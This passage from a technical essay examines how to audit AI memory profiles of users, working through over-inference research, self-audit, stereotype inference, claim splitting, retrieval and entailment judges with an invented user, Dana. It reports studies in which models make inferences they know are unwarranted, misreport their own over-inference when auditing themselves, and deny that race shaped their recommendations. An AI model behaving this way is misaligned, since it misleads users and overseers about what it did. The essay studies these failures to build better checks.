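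The part of MirageBench most like writing a memory profile got the least attention. In it, Sun and colleagues gave each model the three facts and asked outright what it could reasonably infer, with every claim marked as directly stated or inferred. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these claims "incorrect", compared with 41.6% from the tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that models know which inferences are unwarranted and make them anyway, a pattern they call a form of "behavioral dishonesty".

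However, they don't define "incorrect", and it isn't measured with the over-inference formula. It may cover only claims that contradict the person's full profile, in which case an unsupported but harmless guess wouldn't count as incorrect. Models probably over-infer less when someone asks them outright, but we can't tell by how much from the two figures. "Dishonesty" also seems the wrong word for an answer to "what do you think my home looks like?" It fits the letter of recommendation better, because an employer will read "mentored junior colleagues" as a fact.

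A line in a dating profile or a letter is also not a stored memory, but it can become one through the wrong-speaker error, when the memory software mistakes the assistant's draft for the user's own account. The fictional cover letter is much the same mistake. MirageBench is therefore better evidence of how much false material assistants produce about users than of how much ends up in users' memory profiles. The gift task is probably the fairest of the six because it needs little invention, yet more than a quarter of the claims in it had no support.

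### Whether models can audit themselves

An obvious safeguard is to have the model check its own claims. After each task, Sun and colleagues showed the model its response and the three facts again, and asked it to sort its claims into the same four classes. Qwen3-8B put 13.0% of its claims into the two bad classes, while the judge put 48.7% of them there. Kimi K2.5 put 58.2% of its own claims there, more than the judge's 43.1%.

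Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between self-reported and judged over-inference was −0.60, so models with lower self-reported rates tended to over-infer more. Sun and colleagues call the result exploratory, and its 95% interval (−0.90 to +0.06) includes zero. The correlation also depends heavily on a few models. Calculated from the published rates, it is only −0.33 without the two oldest models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, and +0.29 among the eight models with the highest self-reported rates. A low self-reported rate is therefore no reason to trust one model over another, but there is also little basis for preferring the model with the highest rate.

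Self-audit worked better within a single model. Sun and colleagues split each model's 900 responses into halves by how much over-inference the judge found, then tested how well the model's self-reported rates identified the worse half. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen response from the worse half has a higher self-reported rate than one from the better half. Chance is 0.5. Nine models scored between 0.74 and 0.83. The other three, Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-4o mini, scored between 0.58 and 0.65.

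These scores rank whole responses, though, and a memory system would need to rank individual claims. Home descriptions contain far more over-inference than gift suggestions, so a model that gave all its home descriptions lower scores would perform above chance without identifying any bad claims. Sun and colleagues couldn't test claims directly, because the self-audit and the judge divided the responses into different sets of claims.

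### Eight rounds of accumulation

A smaller experiment by Sun and colleagues more closely resembles stored memory. The model starts with three facts and receives one new message in each of eight rounds. After each message, it updates a structured profile with sections for observed facts, preferences, personality traits, demographics and predictions.

By the eighth round, GPT-5.5's profile contained 125 inferred attributes on average, or about eleven for every fact and message it was given. GLM-5.1 reached 121.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 104.5. GPT-5.4 nano stayed at about 15, but it was hardly more careful, because it dropped 82% of its attributes from one round to the next and wrote new ones, while GPT-5.5 dropped 0.4%.

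The pilot used only two invented people, and its instructions favoured keeping existing entries. They told the model not to remove earlier entries "unless the new message directly contradicts them", and a section headed "predictions" is likely to encourage guesses. The results also count inferences but do not show how many the messages supported, so the 125 attributes are not necessarily all errors.

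The instructions allowed a model to remove an entry that a new message contradicted, but Sun and colleagues never saw this happen. In round 2, GPT-5.5 inferred an "urban professional lifestyle". In round 7, the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun", but GPT-5.5 kept the entry. Two people are too few to estimate a rate, but this failure is harder to attribute to the prompt than the growth is.

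### Stereotypes that never reach the profile

A model can also make assumptions about a user without writing them down. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated conversations in which users asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, some of them stereotypically associated with a group. The study tested three small open models and trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the user's age, gender, race or economic status from a model's internal activations.

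After conversations on stereotypically Asian topics such as miso soup, the probe for Gemma 2 9B predicted "Asian" 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. When users asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Indirect requests revealed more of the inference. For example, when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama 3.1 8B for a story about a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

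Stereotyping decreased but persisted when users stated their identity at the start and then discussed topics associated with another group. The probe for Llama still indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of these conversations. Real chats are less extreme than six rounds of only stereotyped remarks, and a probe can detect information in a model without showing that it affects the answers. Neplenbroek and colleagues could push the models back towards a stated identity by adjusting the models' activations. Pushing them towards making no assumptions about the user mostly failed, and their stories and recommendations mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

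In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) measured how users' race affected models' answers. They sent about 120,000 synthetic requests for university and neighbourhood recommendations to seven commercial and open models. Some requests stated the user's race. Others only hinted at it through dialect or details such as volunteer work with an organisation that serves Black communities. The researchers looked up what share of the people at each recommended place belonged to the user's group.

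Stating a race had a large effect, hints such as the volunteer work had a smaller but consistent one, and dialect alone had little. The models often denied the influence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended neighbourhoods that were 12.5% Black on average when a request gave no sign of race. When a request revealed that the user was Black, the average was 17.1% if the model afterwards denied that race had played a part, and 36.5% if it acknowledged the influence. When a request only hinted at race, models acknowledged any influence at most 7.7% of the time.

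Neither study involves stored memory, but both are relevant to what checking a profile can achieve. The entry "volunteers with a Black community organisation" could be faithful to the conversation, and the model could still draw the stereotyped conclusion each time it reads the entry. Removing unsupported entries doesn't prevent inferences that the model makes while answering, and asking the model whether it makes them isn't a reliable test.

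### Prejudice that builds up in memory

Once something is in memory, it can affect decisions on unrelated subjects. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, ran simulations of 100 turns with six models and three memory systems. The simulated user asked exam questions, and another model rewrote up to 30% of them to include a prejudiced aside, such as blaming a setback on some group. Every 20 turns, the researchers had the model score otherwise identical people from different groups on things like expected salary or trustworthiness, from 0 to 100. They measured bias in each domain $d$ as the spread of the average scores across its $K$ groups:

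$$\text{GBV}_d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\bar{s}_k - \bar{s}_d\right)^2}$$

Here $\bar{s}_k$ is the average score for group $k$, and $\bar{s}_d$ is the average across the groups. A model that scored all groups the same would get zero.

At the highest rate of prejudiced messages, the spread had grown by 5.65 points after 80 turns for DeepSeek V3.1 with Mem0, but by only 0.23 points for Claude 3 Haiku with Letta. It also changed little for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. When the researchers injected prejudice about only one domain, bias rose in 70% of the comparisons with other domains, somewhat more than the 50% expected from random drift. However, injecting prejudice about age often reduced the other biases.

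The prejudice in the experiment came from the user's own messages and concerned other people, so this isn't over-inference about the user, and the stored text could have been perfectly faithful. The experiment shows that a passing remark in memory can influence later, unrelated judgments, which is also the danger of an overgeneralised entry. It doesn't show that a model's own guesses about a user get worse over time. *Memory Contagion* (2026) studies a related effect, in which a biased evaluator's preferences pass to later agents through a shared memory, and reports that it doesn't occur in every system.

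### Marking guesses as guesses

Inference is usually defended as necessary for personalisation. Sun and colleagues even argue that eliminating over-inference would mean eliminating personalisation, since only about a quarter of the claims in their test were grounded. This doesn't follow, because their definition of over-inference excludes reasonable inferences. Removing every stereotype and fabrication would still leave about 58% of the claims.

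Assistants' inferences about users are often correct. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred an average of nine personal attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. Discarding all these inferences would lose a lot of useful information, but storing them all as fact would add about two false entries per conversation. Ignoring users' identities can also put some users at a disadvantage. Kantharuban and colleagues found that requests with no sign of race got recommendations close to those for White users, so other users had to reveal more about themselves to get equally fitting ones. They argue that chatbots should take identity into account when the user wants that, and be open about it when they do.

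Sun and colleagues suggest much the same for memory. Each stored item would carry a label showing whether the user stated it, the model inferred it from identifiable evidence, or the model produced it without evidence. The assistant would treat anything without evidence as a hypothesis. Dana's entry could then read "possibly a nurse; mentioned a ward shift", which is faithful even if she turns out to be a porter. The assistant could still use the guess where a mistake would do little harm, such as when suggesting recipes that suit shift work, and ask her before relying on it for anything important.

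However, the label has to remain through later rewriting, and compression tends to remove this kind of qualifier. *Explicit, Not Longer* therefore tests whether a separate labelled field lasts better than a word such as "reportedly" inside the sentence. The label must also be correct. Ma, Wang and colleagues tried a similar approach to reduce prejudice, in which a second model attached a warning to suspect memories before the main model used them. The growth in bias for DeepSeek with Mem0 fell from 5.65 to 2.55 points when DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the warnings, but rose to 6.25 when the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B wrote them.

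## Splitting a profile into claims and searching the conversations for evidence

If a profile carries no such labels, a checker has to go back to the conversations and work out what each entry rests on. The first half of that job is a search. Its inputs are the profile as it stood on a particular date and the sample, with a speaker and a date on every message. Its output is a set of messages for each claim, both for and against, which then go to the judge. The steps are:

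1. Split each entry into claims and drop duplicates.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, with names, dates and scope.
3. Write several queries for each claim, including some for its negation and some for later changes.
4. Run every query through a keyword search and an embedding search, and combine the results.
5. Rerank the combined list by comparing each message with the whole claim.
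6. Return the best messages with their speaker, date and surrounding turns, and keep a record of the queries.

### How finely to split

Scoring a text claim by claim became common with *FActScore*, in which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) collected AI-written biographies of 183 people. Annotators split the biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and looked for each fact in Wikipedia. The score of a text $y$ is the share of its facts $A_y$ that a chosen source $C$ supports:

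$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

ChatGPT scored 58%. Its sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so marking whole sentences right or wrong would have misjudged many of the individual facts.

The score measures whether a given source supports each fact, not whether the fact is true, so it can also be used to measure a profile's faithfulness. But Min and colleagues also assume that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Wikipedia biographies meet these conditions reasonably well, but chat logs don't. It's debatable whether "my ward shift" supports "nurse", a mistake about a parent's illness matters more than one about a favourite colour, and people change their minds over months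 of chats.

The score also depends on how many claims the checker makes out of the text. Suppose, just for the arithmetic, that everything about Dana's diet and her father's care and illness fails, and the rest passes:

| How the checker counts Dana's sentence | Claims | Failures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As one entry | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| As the five claims listed earlier | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| With "cares for her father" and "her father is diabetic" as separate claims | 6 | 3 | 50% |
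| With "has a job", "lives in England", "runs" and "has a father" added as well | 10 | 3 | 30% |

The profile is the same in all four rows. There is no natural place to stop splitting, as Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) show in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* by breaking "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" down as far as "California exists". A workable rule for profiles is to split wherever two parts could rest on different messages, and nowhere else. Strictly, this rule would split the claim about Dana's father in two, since she could mention his diabetes without saying that she looks after him. The example keeps the claim whole because the chats contain nothing about either part. Whatever the rule, error rates for two profiles are comparable only if the checker split both in the same way.

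Duplicates distort the count too. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Ronaldo playing for Corinthians and winning two trophies there. Splitting it into two facts, one per trophy, repeats the club in both, which makes four pieces of information instead of three. Likewise, if five entries in a profile repeated the same mistake about Dana's job, it would be counted five times.

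Splitting too little is also risky. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in an error analysis that models tended to accept statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of the parts. For example, a model could accept "Dana is a nurse in Leeds" based on the train search alone.

### Making a claim stand alone

A claim taken out of its entry can lose a name, date or condition that is essential to its meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search might find Smith opposing regulation in healthcare, and the checker would wrongly reject the claim. They suggest searching once with the short claim and once with the fullest version, and treating the missing context as harmless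 if the verdict is the same.

A checker can preserve a claim's conditions by storing them separately from its core. Liu and colleagues represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, plus any number of qualifiers such as a time or place. A fact with $m$ qualifiers counts as $m+1$ units, so a wrong year makes one unit wrong without affecting the others. "Dana runs four times a week, before work, since January" would have a core (Dana runs) and three qualifiers that the checker can look up one by one. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, this method's scores differed from human ones by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.09 for a method that keeps the qualifiers inside the sentence. The gain is small, but it's also useful to know which part of a profile claim failed.

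Checking claims one at a time can miss facts attributed to the wrong person. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) discusses a generated text about Dick Hanley, a name shared by a man from American football and a swimmer. Wikipedia supports every fact in the text, so its FActScore is 100%, although the facts don't all belong to the same man. In a profile, the mix-up is more likely to be between relatives. The chats may seem to support the claim "she moved to York" if the checker hasn't established who "she" is.

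The added context must come from the profile (its other entries, headings and dates), not the chats. Otherwise the checker can correct an unfaithful claim before testing it. Someone who has seen the dinner request might expand "is a vegetarian" into "wanted a vegetarian dinner for a guest", which is faithful to the chat but isn't the claim in the profile. Claimify, the extraction method in Metropolitansky and Larson, can put implied details in square brackets to show readers what was added. It also sets aside sentences whose ambiguity the context can't resolve, which may well include an entry like "prefers the second version".

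Language models extract claims from text fairly well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 longer texts. One claim misstated its source, and 13 needed more context to make sense.

### Whether splitting improves the check

Evidence is mixed on whether splitting text into claims helps verification. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that the benefit varies with the length of the text and the strength of the verifying model. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) treats lost context as the main risk of splitting, and proposes also scoring the evidence for each part against the full original claim.

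Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They took 399 complex rumours from Twitter, split them into 1,169 sub-claims, and had people mark the passages in news articles that bore on each one. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether the rumours were true. These are its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

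| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated after each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, each with its own passages | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims with no verdicts, each with its own passages | 0.549 |

Splitting clearly helped only when each sub-claim came with its own evidence and a correct verdict. On another dataset, where the model got the same evidence for every sub-claim and no verdicts, F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688.

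Akhter and colleagues had to combine the parts into one verdict on the rumour, but a profile check can simply report a verdict on each claim. They didn't test whether matched passages improve the verdict on a single sub-claim. Still, it seems sensible to search separately for each claim in Dana's sentence rather than give the judge one set of messages for the whole sentence.

### Writing queries for chat logs

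Unlike a Wikipedia article, which is all about its subject, a user's chats are mostly about other things. The evidence for a claim may be three words in a message about a rota, and the next relevant message may come four months later. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in the histories of ten people who talked to an AI companion for up to 120 days. Across 27,218 messages, it labelled which earlier ones a reply had to draw on. In a random sample, only 3.4% of users' messages depended on anything outside the current thread. When a message did, the furthest one it depended on was a median of 2,157 messages back.

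A keyword search put a needed message among its top five results in 24.8% of these cases. The average per person was higher, at 42.4%, because two very long histories dominate the overall figure. The queries were the users' own chat messages, which share few words with the evidence. Behnam and colleagues found it easier to detect a need for past messages in written questions than in chat messages. A profile claim is more like a written question, so a checker should do somewhat better. However, a claim often uses the assistant's word ("nurse") where the user used a different one ("ward").

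For this reason a single query per claim isn't enough. For "Dana is training for a marathon", a checker might use:

- the claim in likely user wording, such as "marathon plan" or "my race in October"
- indirect signs, such as "long run", "taper" or "running shoes"
- the negation, such as "pulled out", "not running it" or "deferred my place"
- events that could change it, such as "injury", "physio" or "pregnant"
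- other people to whom it might apply, such as "my sister's marathon"

Users rarely state the negation of a claim explicitly. For example, someone who isn't vegetarian might ask how long to roast a chicken without ever saying that they eat meat. The query therefore has to cover alternatives to the claim as well as its denial.

A checker can look for chats that conflict with a profile claim by adapting a search from *MEME* (2026), a test of how memory systems handle changing facts. *MEME* plants facts among unrelated chats and uses the search to remove any chat that interferes with them, whereas a checker would keep those chats as evidence. For each fact, *MEME* takes the ten best matches from a combined keyword and embedding search, and a model flags three kinds of conflict. The chat might contradict the fact, as when a jointly owned family home conflicts with "my home is a one-bedroom apartment".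 It might offer an alternative value, such as another software tool with the same function. Or it might mention someone easily confused with the right person, such as Chris Chen when the fact is about Sarah Chen.

Later changes are the hardest to find, because the message that overturns a claim may not mention the claim's subject, as with the cyclist who broke a leg. In one *MEME* case, a memory system had stored an old value, a rule linking it to another fact, and a change to that fact. Its search returned the value and the rule but ranked the change too low to include it. The checker therefore has to work out what the claim depends on and search for that too.

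A language model can write these queries. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User-Aware Recall*, trained one to rewrite questions, rewarding it when the search found the right turns and the final answer was good. They also tagged memories and queries by tense, subjectivity and certainty, so that a query about a present fact would favour memories of present facts. Each of these additions raised F1 by about two points. Their system also ranks results by similarity to the user's profile. This works well for answering questions but would be a mistake in an audit, because it favours messages that resemble the profile being checked.

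### Searching and returning messages

Keyword search ranks messages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The standard formula is BM25. It works well for names and places, and badly when the user and the profile use different words. Embedding search converts queries and messages into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, so "diabetic father" can match "Dad's sugar levels". A common way to combine the two is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each message $d$ the score

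$$\text{RRF}(d) = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{k + r_i(d)}$$

where $r_i(d)$ is the message's rank in list $i$ and $k$ is a constant, often 60. A message that ranks high in either list gets a good score. A slower model can then rerank the best fifty or so by reading each one next to the full claim.

*ContextFact* (2026) reports that where conversations are split into searchable pieces also affects which evidence a search finds. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared searching raw chat histories by single turns from both speakers, by user turns only, and by pairs of a user turn with the assistant's reply. Pairs did worst overall. User turns did best on average across 64 settings, although turns from both speakers contain more of the answers. The assistant's long replies probably interfere with the search. *Back to Basics* (2026) also argues for retrieving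 single turns, because larger pieces dilute the words that matter and condensed versions can lose them.

A single turn is easy to find but hard to interpret. For example, a user's "yes, exactly" is unclear without the assistant's previous message. It therefore makes sense to search individual user messages and return each with a few turns on either side, all in the original wording. The *SAG-Mem-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a suitable store, which keeps complete messages verbatim with their speaker, date and source. In *JustMem*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) search shortened memories and go back to the original conversation when a question depends on exact details. Any question in an audit might depend on them, because an entry may be wrong just because it leaves out the user's "probably".

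The surrounding turns also help the judge recognise fiction and other people's words, including the assistant's. In a pasted email, "I" refers to the sender, and in a role-play the user may write as a Victorian surgeon for forty messages. Tagging such text ("pasted", "fiction", "assistant") and showing the judge the request that introduced it is better than discarding it all, since people also paste their own CVs.

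### Claims that need a count

This kind of search doesn't work for a claim such as "prefers concise answers". Suppose a user has 400 chats and asked for a shorter answer in 12 of them. The search returns five of the 12, and the claim looks well supported. But the user may have asked for more detail in 15 other chats, and nobody searched for those.

To check a trait, the checker has to count the chats that show it, those that show the opposite, and those in which it could have come up. A model can label every chat, or a random sample if labeling them all is too expensive. If 6 chats in a random sample of 100 contain a request for brevity, the share in the whole log is probably between 3% and 12%. It's better to count occasions than messages, because a dozen requests about the same slide deck on one afternoon are weak evidence of a lasting preference. Splitting the count by subject can show,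 for example, that the user wants short answers about code and long ones about history.

Once the assistant has stored "prefers concise answers", it gives shorter answers, so the user has less reason to ask for them and later conversations contain less evidence for the entry. The checker should therefore stop counting at the date when the assistant wrote the entry, if that date is known.

### Reading the whole history instead

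Zhou and colleagues found that searching for evidence works much better than having a model with a long enough context read the entire sample. On LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, a model answered 22.2% correctly when it received the history directly and 78.0% when it received the ten best turns from a search. On a second test, the scores were 24.4% and 56.0%.

These figures overstate the case against long contexts. The model was Qwen3-30B, which is small and old by the standards of late 2026, and its input was limited to the latest 100,000 tokens, so some of the evidence may have been missing. Other comparisons favored long contexts. In *BioMem* (2026), the full conversation beat all four memory methods, including a simple search, on 325 medical questions. In *MEME*, whose histories are only about 35,000 tokens long, GPT-4.1 mini scored 41% with the whole history,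 33% with an embedding search and 25% with a keyword search, but using the whole history cost four to five times as much.

The results roughly fit the idea that reading the full history works when it is short for the model in question and gets worse as it grows. In the histories from Behnam and colleagues, a context window of 128,000 tokens held the needed messages in 45.3% of cases and a window of a million held them in all cases, though holding a message doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. None of these studies tested the strongest current models on a million tokens of real chats, where the results could well be different.

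An audit can combine a full reading of the log with targeted search. The checker can cut the log into blocks of, say, 30,000 tokens and have a model read each block with the complete list of claims, noting every message that bears on any of them. The model reads the log only once, however many claims there are, and can catch indirect evidence that no search query was written to find. Its notes also provide the counts needed to check trait claims. A targeted search then picks up what the model missed. Reading a log of several million tokens in full takes a lot of compute, so for logs that long the search has to find most of the evidence.

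The tests also score answers to questions, which often require only the passage that contains the answer. Checking a claim also requires the passages that count against it, and a method that does well on LongMemEval-S could still fail to find those for the judge.

### Measuring retrieval recall

To measure retrieval recall, the checker needs some facts whose location in the log is already known. If $E$ is the set of turns that contain the evidence for a claim and $R$ is the set that the search returned, then

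$$\text{evidence recall} = \frac{|R \cap E|}{|E|}$$

Jiang and colleagues use evidence recall, the share of needed messages that the search returns. Behnam and colleagues report a hit rate, the share of cases where the search returns at least one needed message. If four messages support a claim and the search finds one, evidence recall is 25%, but the search still counts as a hit. When one message is enough to settle a claim, the hit rate is closer to the probability that the search finds enough evidence to check it.

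One way to get known facts is to plant them. *MEME* used one language model to play a user who mentions a list of facts and another to play the assistant. A third model then matched each fact to the first user turn that conveyed it, however it was worded. It ignored assistant turns and recorded a null if no user turn conveyed the fact. A checker can do the same with a copy of a real log, adding fifty invented facts across scattered chats and running the search for each. Matching each fact to a turn is essential because otherwise a fact the simulated user never mentioned would count as a search failure.

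Planted facts tend to be too easy to find. The instructions in *MEME* required the user to name the subject of each fact, as in "My health condition is…", and real people don't talk like that. Recall on such facts is probably an upper limit for recall on facts that users only imply, as when "my ward shift" suggests a hospital job.

The alternative is to find real facts by hand. Someone reads randomly chosen stretches of the log, notes what the user reveals and in which turn, and writes each fact as it would appear in a profile. They have to find the facts by reading, because a test built with the search engine would contain only facts the engine can find. For facts that change, they should record the latest relevant turn as well as the first, since *MEME*'s rule of taking the first would miss a later change, such as an injury reported in June.

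Fifty facts give only a rough estimate of recall. If the search finds 40 of them, recall is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%. Separate figures for plain statements, indirect remarks and later changes are less precise but still worth calculating, because the overall figure can be good even when the search almost never finds changes.

### The messages behind Dana's profile

Here is what the search returns for Dana, whose profile the checker downloaded on 1 September:

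| Claim | Query that worked | Messages returned |
|---|---|---|
| Dana is a vegetarian | "vegetarian, vegan, no meat" | 9 March, Dana: asks for a vegetarian dinner for a guest |
| Dana is a nurse | "ward, patients, handover, night shift" | 22 April, Dana: mentions "my ward shift" |
| Dana lives in Leeds | "Leeds" | 3 May, Dana: asks for trains from Leeds |
| Dana is training for a marathon | "marathon plan"; "injury, physio, can't run" | 12 January, Dana: asks for a marathon plan; 20 June, Dana: reports an injury |
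| Dana cares for her diabetic father | None of "Dad, diabetes", "insulin", "sugar levels", "looking after my father" | Nothing relevant |

A keyword search for "nurse" would have missed the ward shift, and one for "marathon" could have missed the injury. The turns around the train request may matter more than the request itself, since they could show whether Dana was leaving home or returning to it.

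The queries about Dana's father did return messages, because a search engine lists its closest matches even when none is close. The reranker discarded them all. The checker keeps the failed queries with the claim so the judge can see how thorough the search was.

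## Deciding whether the evidence supports a claim

The search returned messages for four of Dana's claims, and a judge now has to decide whether the messages support them. Researchers call this kind of support *textual entailment*. A passage entails a claim if someone who read and believed the passage would conclude that the claim is almost certainly true. The reader may use ordinary knowledge, such as that wards are in hospitals, but no other facts about the person.

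Research on entailment uses the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral, which roughly match the verdicts supported, contradicted and not found. But a verdict covers everything the search returned, while an entailment label covers only one passage, so "not found" can mean either that no message mentions the subject or that some do but don't establish the claim. Many fact-checking tests combine neutral and contradiction into "not supported". A profile check should keep them separate, because a contradicted claim needs correcting, while the evidence for a "not found" claim may be outside the sample.

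A judge can label the messages one at a time and then combine the labels. A prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) has the judge mark each passage as supporting the whole claim, supporting part of it, refuting it, or irrelevant. If a passage contradicts any important part of a claim, the verdict is "refuted", even if the rest is right. A figure from a different year doesn't by itself refute a claim. For profiles, the judge should also read the messages in date order, since a later message can make an earlier one outdated.

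### A rubric with marks for scope, date and speaker

Five levels are enough to rate the strength of the support. These invented messages show what would put "Dana is a nurse" at each level:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | The user says it | "I'm a nurse" |
| Paraphrase | The user says it in other words | "I've worked in nursing for ten years" |
| One-step inference | It takes one step that most people would accept | "The other nurses on my shift" |
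| Weak support | The message fits the claim, but also fits ordinary alternatives | "My ward shift" |
| None | Nothing in the messages bears on it | A request for a pasta recipe |

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rated real ChatGPT memories on a similar scale, but the scale's lowest level combines unsupported and contradicted memories.

One-step inference and weak support are the hardest to distinguish. It helps to look for an ordinary situation in which the user would have written the same message but the claim would be false. For example, a hospital porter could also have written "my ward shift", so the phrase is only weak support for the claim that the user is a nurse.

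Researchers also disagree about how much evidence a claim needs to count as supported. A judge prompt in *RankJudge* (2026) counts reasonable inferences as grounded. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) told its models to reject a claim if any important part of it was missing, too broad or embellished. This choice can matter more than the quality of the judge. In MirageBench, 41.6% of claims are unsupported if reasonable inferences count as support, and 74.1% if they don't. For Dana's profile, one-step inferences will count and weak support won't.

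Strength isn't enough, because a message can establish something very similar to the claim but about another person or another time. The judge should therefore rate the strength of the basic content and add three marks:

- **Scope:** does the evidence cover as much as the claim, or only one occasion or condition?
- **Date:** does the evidence still hold on the date of the profile?
- **Speaker:** did the user say or accept this, and about themselves?

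A claim is supported if it has at least a one-step inference behind it and passes on scope and speaker. If only the date fails, the claim is stale. Here are the results for Dana's profile of 1 September:

| Claim | Strength | Scope | Date | Speaker | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana is a vegetarian | One-step inference, but about the guest | Fails (one dinner) | Passes | Fails (the guest's diet) | Not found |
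| Dana is a nurse | Weak | Passes | Passes | Passes | Not found |
| Dana lives in Leeds | Weak | Unclear (one journey) | Passes | Passes | Not found |
| Dana is training for a marathon | One-step inference | Passes | Doubtful (injury in June) | Passes | Supported in January, possibly stale |

More context could change the last two verdicts. The Leeds claim would be supported if Dana was setting off from home. The marathon claim would be stale if Dana had broken a leg, but not if Dana only had a blister.

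A single score from 1 to 5 doesn't show how to repair a claim. The vegetarian, nurse and marathon claims might all get a 2, but the vegetarian claim should be deleted or moved to the guest, "nurse" needs a "probably", and the marathon claim should be dated or checked with Dana. Averaging scores over a whole profile loses even more information. A profile with many outdated facts could get the same average as one with many facts that belong to other people, although the first needs better updating and the second better extraction.

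### Small models, language models and people

The judge can be a small model trained only for this task, a general language model, or a person. Small entailment models came first. MiniCheck (2024) is one, trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), MiniCheck was right on 83.1% of about 3,000 hand-labelled claims from biographies, compared with 84.3% for the far larger GPT-4o.

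In 2026 several companies released *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that these models held the top five places on LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard with 29,320 hand-labelled test claims from 11 datasets. The leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing scores 50%. The best published system scored 79.45% in November 2026. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson sell, combines two decision models with a general language model and scored 79.51%.

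The datasets closest to memory profiles contain summaries of dialogues, one of broadcast interviews and the other of meetings. These are the results in percent:

| Judge | Interviews: supported accepted | Interviews: unsupported caught | Meetings: supported accepted | Meetings: unsupported caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 91.3 | 58.1 | 88.1 | 72.7 |
| Decision model A alone | 97.7 | 47.1 | 97.3 | 64.7 |
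| Decision model B alone | 96.9 | 43.0 | 97.3 | 60.7 |

Both decision models missed more than half of the 172 unsupported claims in the interview summaries. That is a small sample, but the result is still poor for anyone hoping to trust every profile claim such a model accepts.

Do Rosario and Atef compared a decision model called Jev with GPT-6 Astra, a leading general model, on 495 claims from the same leaderboard's development data. The two models had almost equal balanced accuracies, at 73.3% and 73.8%, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%. The accuracies were close because Astra also rejected more of the supported claims. Letting Astra reason for longer hardly changed its score, though the prompt told it not to write out any reasoning.

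Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims and Astra cost $8.93, a 187-fold difference. That matters to a company that checks every entry for millions of users. But checking one profile with 500 claims costs about 2 cents with Jev and $4.50 with Astra, so the checker may as well use the model that misses fewer bad claims. Privacy is a better reason to choose a small model, because MiniCheck can run on the checker's own computer and the chats never have to leave it.

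Automatic judges often miss a small error in a sentence that otherwise copies the source. Godbole and Jia (2025) found in *Verify with Caution* that, in summaries and long answers, five older judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared many word pairs with their source. The judges also rejected supported claims that used very different wording. When checking a profile, a judge might therefore wrongly accept "Can't eat grapefruit" because it nearly copies what Dana said about her course of tablets, or reject "diabetic", a fair paraphrase, because the user never used that word.

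Newer judges make the same mistakes. In Hobbs and Hinson's test on news summaries, decision model A caught only 21 of 57 unsupported summaries, most of which had a single wrong detail. GauntletScore caught 33, partly because it checks a summary one sentence at a time, which is another reason to split a profile into claims. On claims from Wikipedia, its typical mistake was to reject a fair paraphrase or a claim with a trivial detail missing.

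Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* that models scored lower when they had to locate the relevant content in longer or multiple sources. This is one more reason not to give the judge the whole log.

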